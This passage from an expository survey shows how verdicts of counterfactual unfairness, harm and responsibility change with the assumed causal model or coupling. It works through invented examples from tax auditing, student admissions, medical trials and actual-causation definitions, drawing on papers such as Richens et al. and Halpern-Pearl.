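The two models give different verdicts for every local except one who earns exactly 0.7. If U has a standard deviation of 0.1 (chosen here for illustration), an audit based on the shifting model would find that nationality changed the decision for 48% of locals, and one based on the mirror model would find 52%. No local would be counted in both figures, but two auditors who compared only the totals could think they broadly agreed.

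The verdicts about immigrants are much firmer. An immigrant who earns 0.4 is flagged. As a local, she would have earned 0.6 in the shifting model and 0.8 in the mirror model, so the decision is unfair under both. With the same standard deviation, the classifier flags half of all immigrants but only 2.3% of locals. However we pair the two groups, at least 95% of the flagged immigrants would not have been flagged if they had been locals. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) develops ranges of this kind for more realistic models. The evidence against the classifier is strong, and the choice of coupling matters mainly for people like Bob.

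A partial reversal of fortunes is plausible, though a complete one is hard to believe. A local doctor earns well above the average, while an immigrant doctor whose diploma the authorities don't recognise may earn less than an immigrant plumber. If the correlation between a person's income as a local and as an immigrant were 0.5, Bob's counterpart would have about a 12% chance of being flagged. With no correlation, the chance would be 50%.

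Strictly, the classifier as a whole fails the definition in both models, because it treats somebody unfairly in each. But the verdict on a whole classifier can also change with the model. Suppose the tax authority adjusts for nationality and flags anyone who earns more than 0.1 below the average for their own group. This rule is fair in the shifting model, because changing someone's nationality leaves them just as far above or below their group's average. In the mirror model, Bob is 0.2 above the local average and his counterpart is 0.2 below the immigrant average, so the rule is unfair because the authority would flag the counterpart but not Bob.

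The adjusted classifier flags equal shares of locals and immigrants, a property known as demographic parity. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, uses a similar construction to dispute a published claim that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent. He takes a score that measures how many standard deviations a person is from their group's average, so that the scores have the same distribution in every group. Let ρ be the correlation between one person's outcomes in the two groups. If someone scores z, their score in the other group would be drawn from a normal distribution with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². The two scores are certain to match only if ρ is 1. Bob scores 2, so in the other group he would score 2 under the shifting model, where ρ is 1, and −2 under the mirror model, where ρ is −1. Silva argues that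 for any non-trivial predictor with demographic parity, an adversary could find a model that fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair.

### Three disputes about one student

Bob's two models have the same graph and differ only in how the background acts. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) lists more ways in which reasonable people could disagree. Its example is a university that predicts who will graduate on time and admits the likeliest students to an honours programme. The university knows each student's race, whether she has a job and how many hours she studies. It doesn't know her motivation, which affects both her studying and her chance of graduating. In the paper's graph, race influences whether a student needs a job, and having a job affects her studying. The paper cites official US figures in which 25% of Asian-American full-time students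 had jobs, compared with at least 35% of students of other races.

Even the arrow from race to job involves a coupling. Consider a student who has a job and belongs to a group in which 35% have one, compared with 25% of Asian-Americans. If nothing confounds the comparison, the probability that she would not have had a job if she had been Asian-American is at least (0.35 − 0.25) ÷ 0.35, or 2/7, and could be as high as 1. To keep the other disputes separate, suppose we know that she would not have had one.

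The following numbers are invented. Let weekly hours of study be

S = 20 − 5J + U,

where J is 1 for students with a job and U is motivation, measured in hours. The student has a job and studies for 14 hours, so U = −1. To be fair, the university adds five hours to the total of anyone with a job and admits those who reach 20. Her adjusted total is 19, so it rejects her. Without the job she would have studied for 19 hours, and it would still have rejected her. The decision is fair.

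**Adding an edge.** Russell and colleagues ask whether race might also affect study time directly. Suppose family duties take two hours of study a week from students of her race, whether or not they have a job. Given her 14 hours of study, U = 14 − 20 + 5 + 2 = 1. In the other group, she would have had neither the job nor the duties and would have studied 21 hours. The university would have admitted her, so the decision is unfair.

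If students with jobs study two hours less in one group than in the other, that is some evidence for the extra edge, but it isn't conclusive, because motivation might also influence who takes a job. If students in one group work mostly out of need and those in the other mostly out of ambition, the working students would differ in motivation, and their study hours could differ without any direct effect of race.

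**Redrawing the line between signal and noise.** In the original graph, the student studies one hour less than the typical student with a job. The first model attributed this to her motivation, which would be the same in any group. But her motivation may add an hour while awkward shifts take away two. Without the job, she would then have studied for 21 hours, and the decision is again unfair. The university's records contain only the total of 14 hours, which fits both explanations, so asking her employer for the rota would be more useful than collecting data on more students.

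**Exempting a path.** If the university drops the adjustment and requires 18 hours, rejecting her at 14 is unfair by the original equation, because she would have studied for 19 hours without the job. Russell and colleagues imagine a strict meritocrat who replies that hours of study should not get a counterfactual value, since students ought to answer for how much they work. He would keep her hours at 14 when changing her race, which makes the rejection fair. He can accept every equation in the model and still disagree about which effects of race the university should correct for, a question that no rota or survey will settle.

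Requiring a predictor to be fair in every plausible model would avoid these disputes, but it would severely limit the information the predictor could use. To be fair in both models of Bob's income, a classifier has to treat people who are 0.2 above their group's average exactly like people who are 0.2 below it, so it could use only the size of the gap and not its direction. Every further model adds constraints, and Russell and colleagues conclude that in the limit only a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer, is fair in all of them. They propose training for approximate fairness across a handful of rival models instead.

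### Audits without a causal model

Some recent audits try to do without a model. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that neutralises the inputs that stand in for protected attributes and checks whether the hiring software's decision changes. The tool needs only query access to the software. According to the paper, this approach answers a narrower question, namely whether the software's own use of such inputs changed a particular decision.

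*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) examines credit decisions. It points out that changing only an applicant's recorded race is a poor test of discrimination, because segregation ties race to postcode and a lender can discriminate through the postcode. The paper instead matches applicants from different groups who are alike in the financial features that should determine creditworthiness, though it explicitly does not claim that this comparison is causally valid.

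Matching on income would clear the tax authority's original classifier, because the classifier gives the same decision to any two people with equal incomes, such as Bob and an immigrant who also earns 0.9. This is the meritocrat's verdict, since matching on income has the same effect as exempting the path from nationality through income. An auditor who regarded income as a proxy for nationality would neutralise it and might reach the opposite conclusion. These audits are useful for catching software that reacts to a name or a postcode, but the auditor still has to decide which differences between groups are legitimate when choosing which features to match or neutralise.

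### Changing the background instead of the laws

All the counterfactuals so far change a fact by overriding one equation and keeping the background fixed. A backtracking counterfactual does the reverse. It keeps every equation and asks what background would have produced the different fact. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, formalise the idea with this example:

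X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = X + Y + U₃.

Suppose we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so that the background values are 1, 1 and −1, and we ask what Z would have been if Y had been 3. The usual method sets Y to 3 directly and leaves X at 1, which gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. With backtracking, Y can be 3 only if X or U₂ had been different. Raising U₂ to 2 also gives Z = 3, but raising X to 2 gives Z = 4, and splitting the increase equally between the two gives Z = 3.5.

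There are infinitely many such answers, so the method has to weight them. It uses the backtracking conditional, a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds given the actual one, which measures how similar two possible worlds are. According to *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), when background values can be recovered exactly from the data, one of the backtracking answers always matches the usual one, as Z = 3 does here. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that an analyst can move gradually from allowing backtracking to forbidding it by choosing which variables to hold fixed.

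Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, apply backtracking to discrimination, partly because they doubt that an imagined change of race has a clear meaning. They keep the protected attribute fixed and ask what else would have had to be different for the person to get another decision. The original classifier would flag Bob, still a local, if his income were more than 0.4 lower. The average local, who earns 0.7, is 0.2 above the threshold, and the average immigrant is right on it. So the classifier leaves immigrants with much less margin than locals.

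This comparison gives the same result in the shifting and mirror models. Nobody changes nationality in it, so it doesn't matter which immigrant is Bob's counterpart, and the sign of U doesn't affect the size of the change in income. This is an advantage over the usual definition, but it arises because the comparison answers a different question, and the comparison also requires choosing a similarity measure.

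In Bynum and colleagues' main example, an employer makes an offer to anyone who belongs to the majority group or whose qualification score is above 0. Scores follow a standard normal distribution. A minority applicant who scores −1 therefore gets no offer. One backtracking conditional in the paper treats qualifications as freely changeable and redraws her score from the whole population, which puts it above 0 half of the time. Another redraws it from a distribution centred on her present score, with a standard deviation of 1, which puts it above 0 only 16% of the time. The first may suit a school-leaver choosing a career, and the second may suit someone who has to reapply next month.

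The analyst must also specify an opportunity set, the changeable attributes that count as a person's opportunities. Bynum and colleagues simulated hiring with two age groups and two qualifications. When both qualifications were equally common in the two groups, any predictor that avoided age and age-related circumstances gave individuals equal opportunities. When age-related circumstances affected one of the qualifications, no predictor did, not even a random one, because the inequality arose before anyone applied. But if the analyst considers that imbalance morally acceptable and removes the qualification from the opportunity set, a predictor that ignores it can easily give equal opportunities. Whether to remove the qualification is much the same dispute as the one over the student's hours of study.

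### Pairing groups by transport

*Transporting the Past* (2026) recasts backtracking in terms of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) had already used transport to replace causal equations altogether. It compares the distributions of two groups to two piles of sand. A transport plan assigns each grain in the first pile a place in the second, and a person's counterfactual counterpart is the person at the assigned place. Formally, the plan is a coupling, a joint distribution whose margins are the observed distributions of the two groups.

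Optimal transport selects the plan with the lowest average cost, usually the squared distance moved. In the income example, the shifting model moves everyone by 0.2, so its cost is 0.04. The mirror model has the same average move, but people move by different amounts. If incomes have a standard deviation of 0.1, its cost is 0.04 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.08. Optimal transport therefore selects the shifting model, under which the tax authority did not treat Bob unfairly. With a single attribute, the lowest-cost plan always preserves ranks.

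The method is more useful with several attributes. De Lara and colleagues apply it to the measurements of 247 men and 260 women. The counterpart of a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg is a woman who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg. Changing only his recorded sex would produce a very untypical woman. The plan also avoids counterparts with impossible values, because it has to reproduce the second group's distribution. In contrast, a linear causal model that De Lara and colleagues fitted to data on US law students gave some counterparts grade averages above the maximum of 4.0.

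They prove that optimal transport gives the same counterparts as the true causal model under certain conditions. The protected attribute must have no causes among the other attributes and share no hidden causes with them, and a person's group and attributes must determine the background exactly. The true map from actual to counterfactual attributes must also be the gradient of a convex function, which is a generalisation of an increasing function to several dimensions. Linear models with additive noise meet the last condition. (The theorem also needs distributions that have densities and finite variances.)

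When the true model is non-linear, optimal transport can pair people differently from that model, however much data is available. In a simple example, the first attribute is X₁ = U₁ and the second is X₂ = A × X₁² + U₂. Changing A from 0 to 1 leaves the first attribute unchanged and adds its square to the second. Optimal transport would not recover this map, because the second attribute's new value depends on the first but not the other way round, so the map is not the gradient of any function.

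The analyst still has to choose the units, the cost function and the coupling. Squared distance depends on units, so measuring height in metres instead of centimetres will generally change who is paired with whom. Admissible couplings include one that pairs people at random. De Lara and colleagues acknowledge that no quantitative rule selects the coupling and that intuition and feasibility guide the choice.

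They also prove that this freedom can be abused, because any classifier with demographic parity is counterfactually fair under some transport plan. Suppose a classifier flags 10 of 100 locals and 10 of 100 immigrants. Its owner and a critic can each choose a plan that reproduces the data perfectly. The owner can pair the flagged locals with the flagged immigrants, so that everyone gets the same decision as their counterpart. The critic can pair the flagged people in each group with unflagged people in the other, so that nationality changes the decision for 20 of the 100 locals.

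De Lara and colleagues conclude that practitioners must be able to justify their counterfactual model unless legal experts have imposed one. The tax authority would have to explain why a particular immigrant is the right counterpart for Bob. A good explanation would have to draw on how nationality affects earnings, the causal knowledge that transport was meant to make unnecessary.

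## How harm verdicts change with the model

When someone claims that an AI system harmed them, the alleged cause is something the system did or advised, not the person's race or nationality. A hospital can test treatment advice in a randomised trial, but, as with the dosing software, the results may not show whether the advice harmed a particular patient.

### A formula for harm

The most widely accepted philosophical definition is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this account into a formula. If an agent takes action a in circumstances x and outcome y follows, the harm is

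h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that might have occurred instead. (On a continuous scale it becomes an integral.)

- M is the structural causal model.
- ā is the default action, which serves as the baseline, and Y_ā is the outcome it would have produced.
- U is the person's utility, a number for how good a result is for her.
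- P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) is the probability of the alternative outcome, given what the agent did and what followed. Computing it requires abduction.
- max{0, …} counts an alternative only if the person would have fared better in it, and by how much.

Swapping the two utilities in the definition of harm gives the definition of benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default. A trial can measure that gain, but the gain alone doesn't determine the harm, because many pairs of benefit and harm have the same difference.

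If U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the harm to a patient who died is the probability that she would have survived under the default action. This is called the probability of necessity.

### One trial, three verdicts

Suppose 50% of patients with a disease recover untreated, 80% recover when doctors follow an AI system's treatment advice, and the rest in each group die. At least three different populations could produce these results.

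| Type of patient | Untreated | Treated | Population 1 | Independent outcomes | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | Recovers | Recovers | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Helped | Dies | Recovers | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Harmed | Recovers | Dies | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Never recovers | Dies | Dies | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance that the treatment harmed a treated patient who died | | | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

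In every column, the first two rows add up to the 80% who recover with treatment, and the first and third add up to the 50% who recover without it. A treated patient who died was either harmed by the treatment or would have died without it too. The treatment certainly did not harm her in population 1 and certainly did in population 2.

Richens and colleagues' opening example has the same recovery rates. Half of the patients die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, while a second cures 80% and kills 20%. The first produces population 1, because half of the patients would recover anyway and it cures 60% of the other half, or 30% of the total. The second kills patients at the same rate whether or not they would have recovered untreated, so half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it, as in the middle column. The expected harm is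 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the first, which seems right, but the doctors in the example know how each treatment works. Someone who had seen only the trial results would have no reason to prefer either.

The middle column suits a treatment whose failures are pure chance. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) rejects the assumption that hidden factors determine every outcome, and likewise treats the outcomes with and without the cause as independent. The patient's death is then no evidence of how she would have fared untreated, so her chance of having been harmed is the untreated recovery rate of 50%.

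If a court requires her family to show that the treatment "more likely than not" caused her death, they can win only if the treatment harms more than 10% of the population. When the outcomes are independent, it harms exactly 10%, so the claim narrowly fails. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe a stricter reading of US malpractice law, under which a provider is liable only if someone could have determined, at the time of treatment, that the bad outcome would not occur without the provider's actions. At that time, this patient's chance of being harmed was at most 20%, so her family would lose in all three populations.

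Of every 50 patients who died after their hospital ignored the AI's advice to treat them, between 30 and 50 would have recovered with treatment, so there is at least a 60% chance that the lack of treatment caused any given death. Under the "more likely than not" standard, a claim against such a hospital would therefore succeed under every coupling. The success of a claim against a hospital that followed the advice would depend on the coupling.

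More information about patients can show that a treatment harms someone. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, applies the Fréchet bounds within each group of similar people and averages the results. If μ₀ and μ₁ are a group's recovery rates without and with treatment, the harmed share of the population lies between the average of max(0, μ₀ − μ₁) and the average of min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁). With no information about groups, the recovery example gives a range of 0 to 20%. Suppose that treatment raises recovery from 20% to 90% in half the patients but lowers it from 80% to 70% in the other half. The overall rates are still 50% and 80%, but the treatment must harm at least 10% of the second half, or 5% of all patients. The upper limit stays at 20%.

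Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on job counselling for unemployed people. Switching from privately run to publicly run counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. Judging by those averages alone, the switch might have harmed nobody. Once Kallus took the participants' characteristics into account, the lower limit on the harmed share rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the switch must have kept some people out of work. The method cannot identify those people. Kallus also proves that data determine the harmed share exactly only if, in almost every group of people with the same characteristics, one of the two options always leads to the same outcome.

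### Machines that try to avoid harm

Richens and colleagues want AI systems to take harm into account when they choose an action. They propose that a system maximise

V = U − λh,

where λ, the harm aversion, sets how much extra weight harm receives. With λ = 0 the system maximises ordinary utility.

They tested the idea on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The model predicts the reduction in a patient's symptoms as

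y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε,

where a is the daily dose, f is a smooth curve, the coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary at random, and ε is noise. The baseline is no drug. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 mg to 17.3 mg a day. Near the dose with the best average result, small improvements came with large increases in harm. Giving up 0.2% of the average improvement halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduced it by 90%.

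These figures depend on the trials and on a coupling, the assumption that the same ε appears in a patient's outcome with and without the drug. Because ε is the same, it cancels when we compare the two outcomes. Suppose a dose improves symptoms by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points across patients, and ε has a standard deviation of 10. If ε stays the same, about 2% of patients do worse on the drug than they would have without it. If each dose instead comes with a new draw of ε, the standard deviation of the difference is √(25 + 100 + 100) = 15 points, and about 25% do worse.

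The paper's broader argument concerns what it calls factual objectives, which score an action only by the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome. Most machine-learning systems use objectives of this kind. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. They prove that for every factual objective, there is some change in how actions produce outcomes after which the objective favours a strictly harmful action, even if the system retrains. (The theorem requires that the person cares to some extent about outcomes and that the system has at least two alternatives to the default.)

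A designer could make a system avoid the second treatment by penalizing deaths under it more heavily. Now suppose the treatments swap mechanisms, so that the first kills 20% of patients and the second harms nobody. Recovery is still 80% under both, so the data for retraining would be the same as before, and the retrained system would still recommend the first treatment, which is now the harmful one.

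A system that maximises V never chooses a strictly harmful action, provided it knows the true causal model. After the swap, its outcome data would be unchanged too, so it would make the same mistake until someone corrected its model. The theorem is a good argument for giving AI systems knowledge of how treatments work, but it does not show that they could learn this from outcomes. Richens and colleagues suggest using upper bounds on harm when the model is unknown.

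Their method is more convincing when the counterfactual is easy to establish. In another of their examples, an investor has put $80 into shares and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds a certain $10 to the return. A common way to limit risk is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected return. With a multiplier of 0.004, the clever trade scores 110 − 0.004 × 10,000 = 70 and cancelling scores 80, so the assistant cancels. A harm-averse assistant would never do this, because cancelling costs the investor money whenever the shares would have done well. The coupling is hardly in doubt here, since a small investor's decisions do not move the market.

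### Better off than what?

Richens and colleagues' formula requires a default action, and they say the right one depends on the question. A natural default is a placebo when the question is how much harm a medicine causes, and standard clinical practice when the question is how much harm negligence causes.

The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict even if everyone agrees on the coupling. Suppose that 80% of patients recover under the AI's advice, 85% with usual care and 95% with the best available treatment. Suppose also that the treatments differ only in strength, so a patient who recovers under one option would also recover under any option with a higher recovery rate. The table shows, for each baseline, the chance that a patient who followed the advice and died would have survived.

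| Baseline | Recovery rate | Chance she would have survived | Range over all couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Usual care | 85% | 1/4 | 1/4 to 1 |
| Best available treatment | 95% | 3/4 | 3/4 to 1 |

For example, 15 of every 20 patients who die after following the advice would still have died with usual care. The advice did not harm the patient compared with no treatment, but it probably did compared with the best treatment. With that baseline, the coupling no longer affects the result of the "more likely than not" test, because even the lowest possible chance that the best treatment would have saved the patient is above one half.

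Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a definition that replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being below which a person counts as badly off. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an action in a simple deterministic case is harmful if it leaves the person below the default utility and another action would have left her better off. Suppose that the AI's advice leaves a patient at 5 on a ten-point scale of health and that usual care would have left her at 6. The advice harmed her if the default is 7, but not if it is 4. If instead no other action, including usual care, would have left her above 5, the advice did not harm her, however high the default.

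The definition usefully separates what a patient could reasonably expect from what would have happened to her. Richens and colleagues object that it sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple models. It also does not solve the coupling problem. A patient who died fared worse than any sensible default, so the verdict on her treatment still depends on whether something else would have saved her.

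Changing the baseline from one decision to the next can also lead a decision-maker back to the option they started with. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct an example with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis.

- With no treatment, one sixth of patients die within a year and the rest still have latent tuberculosis.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop a form that resists even strong drugs.
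- With weak antibiotics, one sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop a form that resists weak drugs.

In this example, the outcomes from worst to best are death, resistance to strong drugs, resistance to weak drugs, latent disease, cure with side effects and cure without side effects. Under any coupling of patients' outcomes across treatments, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds worse off than no treatment. If a hospital switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, each switch would help at least as many patients as it harmed, but the final treatment would harm most patients compared with no treatment.

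Sawant and Stensrud conclude that hospitals should compare average utilities instead. Ranking by averages cannot produce a circle, but it depends on how much better one outcome is than another. They give two utility scales that rank the three options in opposite orders. Richens and colleagues' method also avoids the circle, because it keeps one baseline throughout and so gives each treatment a single score. It also accounts for the size of each loss, whereas counting harmed patients treats a cure with side effects and a death as equally bad compared with a perfect cure.

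### Mueller and Pearl against Sarvet and Stensrud

People disagree about whether doctors should use counterfactual harm when choosing treatments. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that they should, and that surveys of patients who choose their own treatment can reveal harm that a trial does not. In their invented example of a drug for a deadly disease, about 49% of trial patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the results for men and women are practically identical. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether or not they take it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who decline it.

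For men, the two sources together determine everything.

1. Of every 100 men, 70 choose the drug, of whom 49 survive, and 30 decline it, of whom 21 survive.
2. When a trial gives the drug to all 100, 49 survive. The men who would have chosen it account for all 49, so every man who would have declined it dies.
3. When a trial withholds the drug from all 100, 21 survive. The men who would have declined it account for all 21, so every man who would have chosen it dies.
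4. The drug therefore saves 49 men in 100 and kills 21.

The same reasoning shows that the drug saves 28 women in 100 and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take it without hesitation, but that the 21% risk is a serious concern for men.

Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish this counterfactual harm from what they call interventionist harm, which occurs when a treatment lowers the expected utility of patients who share the same relevant features. An experiment can measure interventionist harm without assuming anything about couplings. By this definition, the trial shows no harm to men, since the drug raises their survival rate by 28 percentage points. Mueller and Pearl took this as evidence that the interventionist approach misses something important.

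Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that Mueller and Pearl left out a relevant feature, the treatment each patient intends to take. The drug raises the death rate from 30% to 100% among men who would decline it, but lowers it from 100% to 30% among men who would choose it. These are ordinary interventional effects in two groups that a doctor can identify by asking. If doctors give the drug only to men who want it, 70% of men survive, compared with 49% if everyone takes it. A man who asks for the drug has no chance of being killed by it when he would otherwise have lived, so he would be wrong to worry about the 21% risk for men overall.

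Sarvet and Stensrud also prove a general result. When researchers can properly combine trial and survey data, the data show that a treatment harms somebody counterfactually if and only if they show that it raises the death rate among those who intended to take it or those who intended to avoid it. This fully answers Mueller and Pearl's example on the question of detecting harm. Both analyses still need the survey, and Mueller and Pearl showed how much it can add. But the survey rarely determines the exact share of people harmed. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that this requires each intention group to have a certain outcome under at least one of the options. The example met this condition because the men were exceptionally good at avoiding whichever option would have killed them.

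A doctor's intentions can be just as informative. Suppose that in the recovery example, 92% of patients recover when doctors decide for themselves whom to treat, compared with 80% when everyone receives the treatment. If the treatment never harmed anyone, recovery would be highest when everyone received it, so at least 12% of patients must be people who would die with the treatment but recover without it. This rules out population 1. It also means that if a treated patient in the trial died, the chance that the treatment harmed them rises to at least 12/20, or 60%. A hospital testing an AI adviser could learn more by having doctors record what they intend to do before they see its advice.

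### Giving harm extra weight

The two approaches can recommend different treatments when a doctor considers it worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one. Suppose that each death the treatment causes counts three times as much as each death it prevents. Per 100 patients, the treatment scores 30 in population 1. In population 2 it scores 50 − 3 × 20 = −10, so the doctor would withhold it and 50 patients would recover instead of 80. Sarvet and Stensrud warn that, in general, more people will die under policies that use counterfactual utilities, and that nobody could check afterwards whether such a policy had achieved its aim. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided".

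Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, illustrate the danger with two guns. One kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7, and the outcomes are independent. Switching to the safer gun would save a player who would have died only with the first (probability 6/42) and kill one who would have died only with the second (probability 5/42). A rule that counts a life saved half as much as a life taken scores switching at 3/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so it recommends the deadlier gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil propose calculating the chance of survival with each gun before applying the weights. Switching then scores ½ × (6/7 − 5/6) = +1/84.

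They do not apply this remedy to every case with the same numbers. Suppose one snakebite antidote fails in the one sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the one seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. Switching antidotes would now kill particular people whose genes would have let them survive with the original one, so reluctance to switch is easier to understand. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, so the difference comes entirely from the background explanation, which is chance for the guns and a lasting trait for the antidotes.

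Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the weighted rule in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, applying the same figures to a judge's choice between release and cash bail. About 83% of arrested people would avoid rearrest if released, and about 86% would if required to post bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail would prevent rearrest for 14% of people and cause it for 12%. A judge might reasonably prefer release because bail is state coercion. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as the axioms apply to everything that could have happened rather than only to what did. They also object that, under mild conditions, Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy gives the same recommendations as some ordinary utility function and so removes the special weight on harm.

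Their proof rebuts the charge of incoherence, but the judge still has to know how many people bail harms. The 12% figure assumes independence, and the same rearrest rates are compatible with any figure from 0 to 14%. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if it is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each depend on one possible outcome. If treatment doesn't change the utility for people who would fare the same either way, an additive utility must weigh harm and benefit equally.

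A hospital that wants to give harm triple weight therefore needs either a coupling or a rule for deciding without one. Sarvet and Stensrud note that several such rules exist and can disagree. In the recovery example, the treatment could score anywhere from −10 to 30 per 100 patients, while withholding it scores 0. A hospital that chose the option with the better worst case would withhold the treatment. A hospital that minimised its greatest possible regret would use it, because wrongly withholding it could lose 30 points and wrongly using it only 10.

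## How responsibility verdicts change with the model

A harm verdict requires comparing how a person fared with how she would have fared otherwise. A responsibility verdict also requires identifying who or what caused the outcome, and usually several people and systems contributed. Courts commonly start with the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act.

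The test works well when only one thing made the difference. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, describe a car that a human driver and a driving assistant control jointly. The driver is distracted, but a detector alerts the assistant to an obstacle ahead, and the assistant brakes in time. The car would have hit the obstacle if the assistant had not braked, so the assistant prevented a collision.

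Now suppose the driver had been paying attention and had braked too. Braking by either the driver or the assistant would have been enough, so by the but-for test, neither of them prevented the collision. The same can happen with blame. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) imagines two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river. If 50 kg is enough to kill the fish, each company can truthfully tell a court that the fish would have died anyway.

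### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome, to deal with such cases. They published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. The 2015 version takes a structural causal model and the values of its background variables as given. X = x is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

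1. X did equal x, and the outcome did occur.
2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other observed variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions by itself.

In symbols, the second condition is

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ,

where M is the model, u the background values, w the actual values of W, and φ the outcome.

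With W empty, the second condition is the but-for test. X can stand for several variables at once, so the definition also covers the two polluters. The fish would have lived if neither company had dumped anything, but not if only one had refrained. The two acts together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it. The third condition excludes irrelevant details, so dropping a lit match can count as a cause of a fire, but dropping a lit match and sneezing cannot.

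Any doubt about the background values carries over into the verdict. If we don't know whether a patient would have survived without a treatment, we don't know whether the treatment was an actual cause of her death. But even when nobody disputes the background, the verdict can change with the choice of observed variables.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

It seems wrong to hold one voter in a landslide as responsible for the result as one voter in a tie-break. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

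1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the event. If the event is not a cause at all, its degree is 0. They use the 2001 definition of a cause, which lets the analyst change other variables, within limits, as well as hold them fixed.

If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any single vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six majority voters has a degree of 1. The driving assistant has a degree of 1 for preventing the collision when the driver is distracted, but only 1/2 when the driver brakes too. Chockler and Halpern suggest using this measure to check designs for fault tolerance, because a component with a degree of 1 has no backup.

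They define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting. A situation is a model M together with background values u. The agent considers various situations possible and gives each a probability, so

blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × (degree of responsibility in that situation).

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If none of them knows which rifle is live, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

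This definition explicitly includes uncertainty about the model in the verdict, so someone has to decide whose uncertainty counts. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of this side effect, his blame is 0 by his own beliefs. A lawyer could reply that he should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure, and by the beliefs he would then have had, his blame is high. Similarly, suppose a developer skips standard safety tests and thinks a fatal flaw has a 1% chance, when the tests would have made her almost certain of it. Her blame for a resulting death could be about 0.01 by her own beliefs, or nearly 1 by the beliefs she would have had after testing. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ on whether to use what the agent believed before acting, should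 have believed, or believed afterwards.

Both measures deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the merits of the available alternatives, so they cannot settle moral responsibility alone.

### Whose rock hit first

In the best-known example of a verdict that depends on the choice of variables, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, although Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

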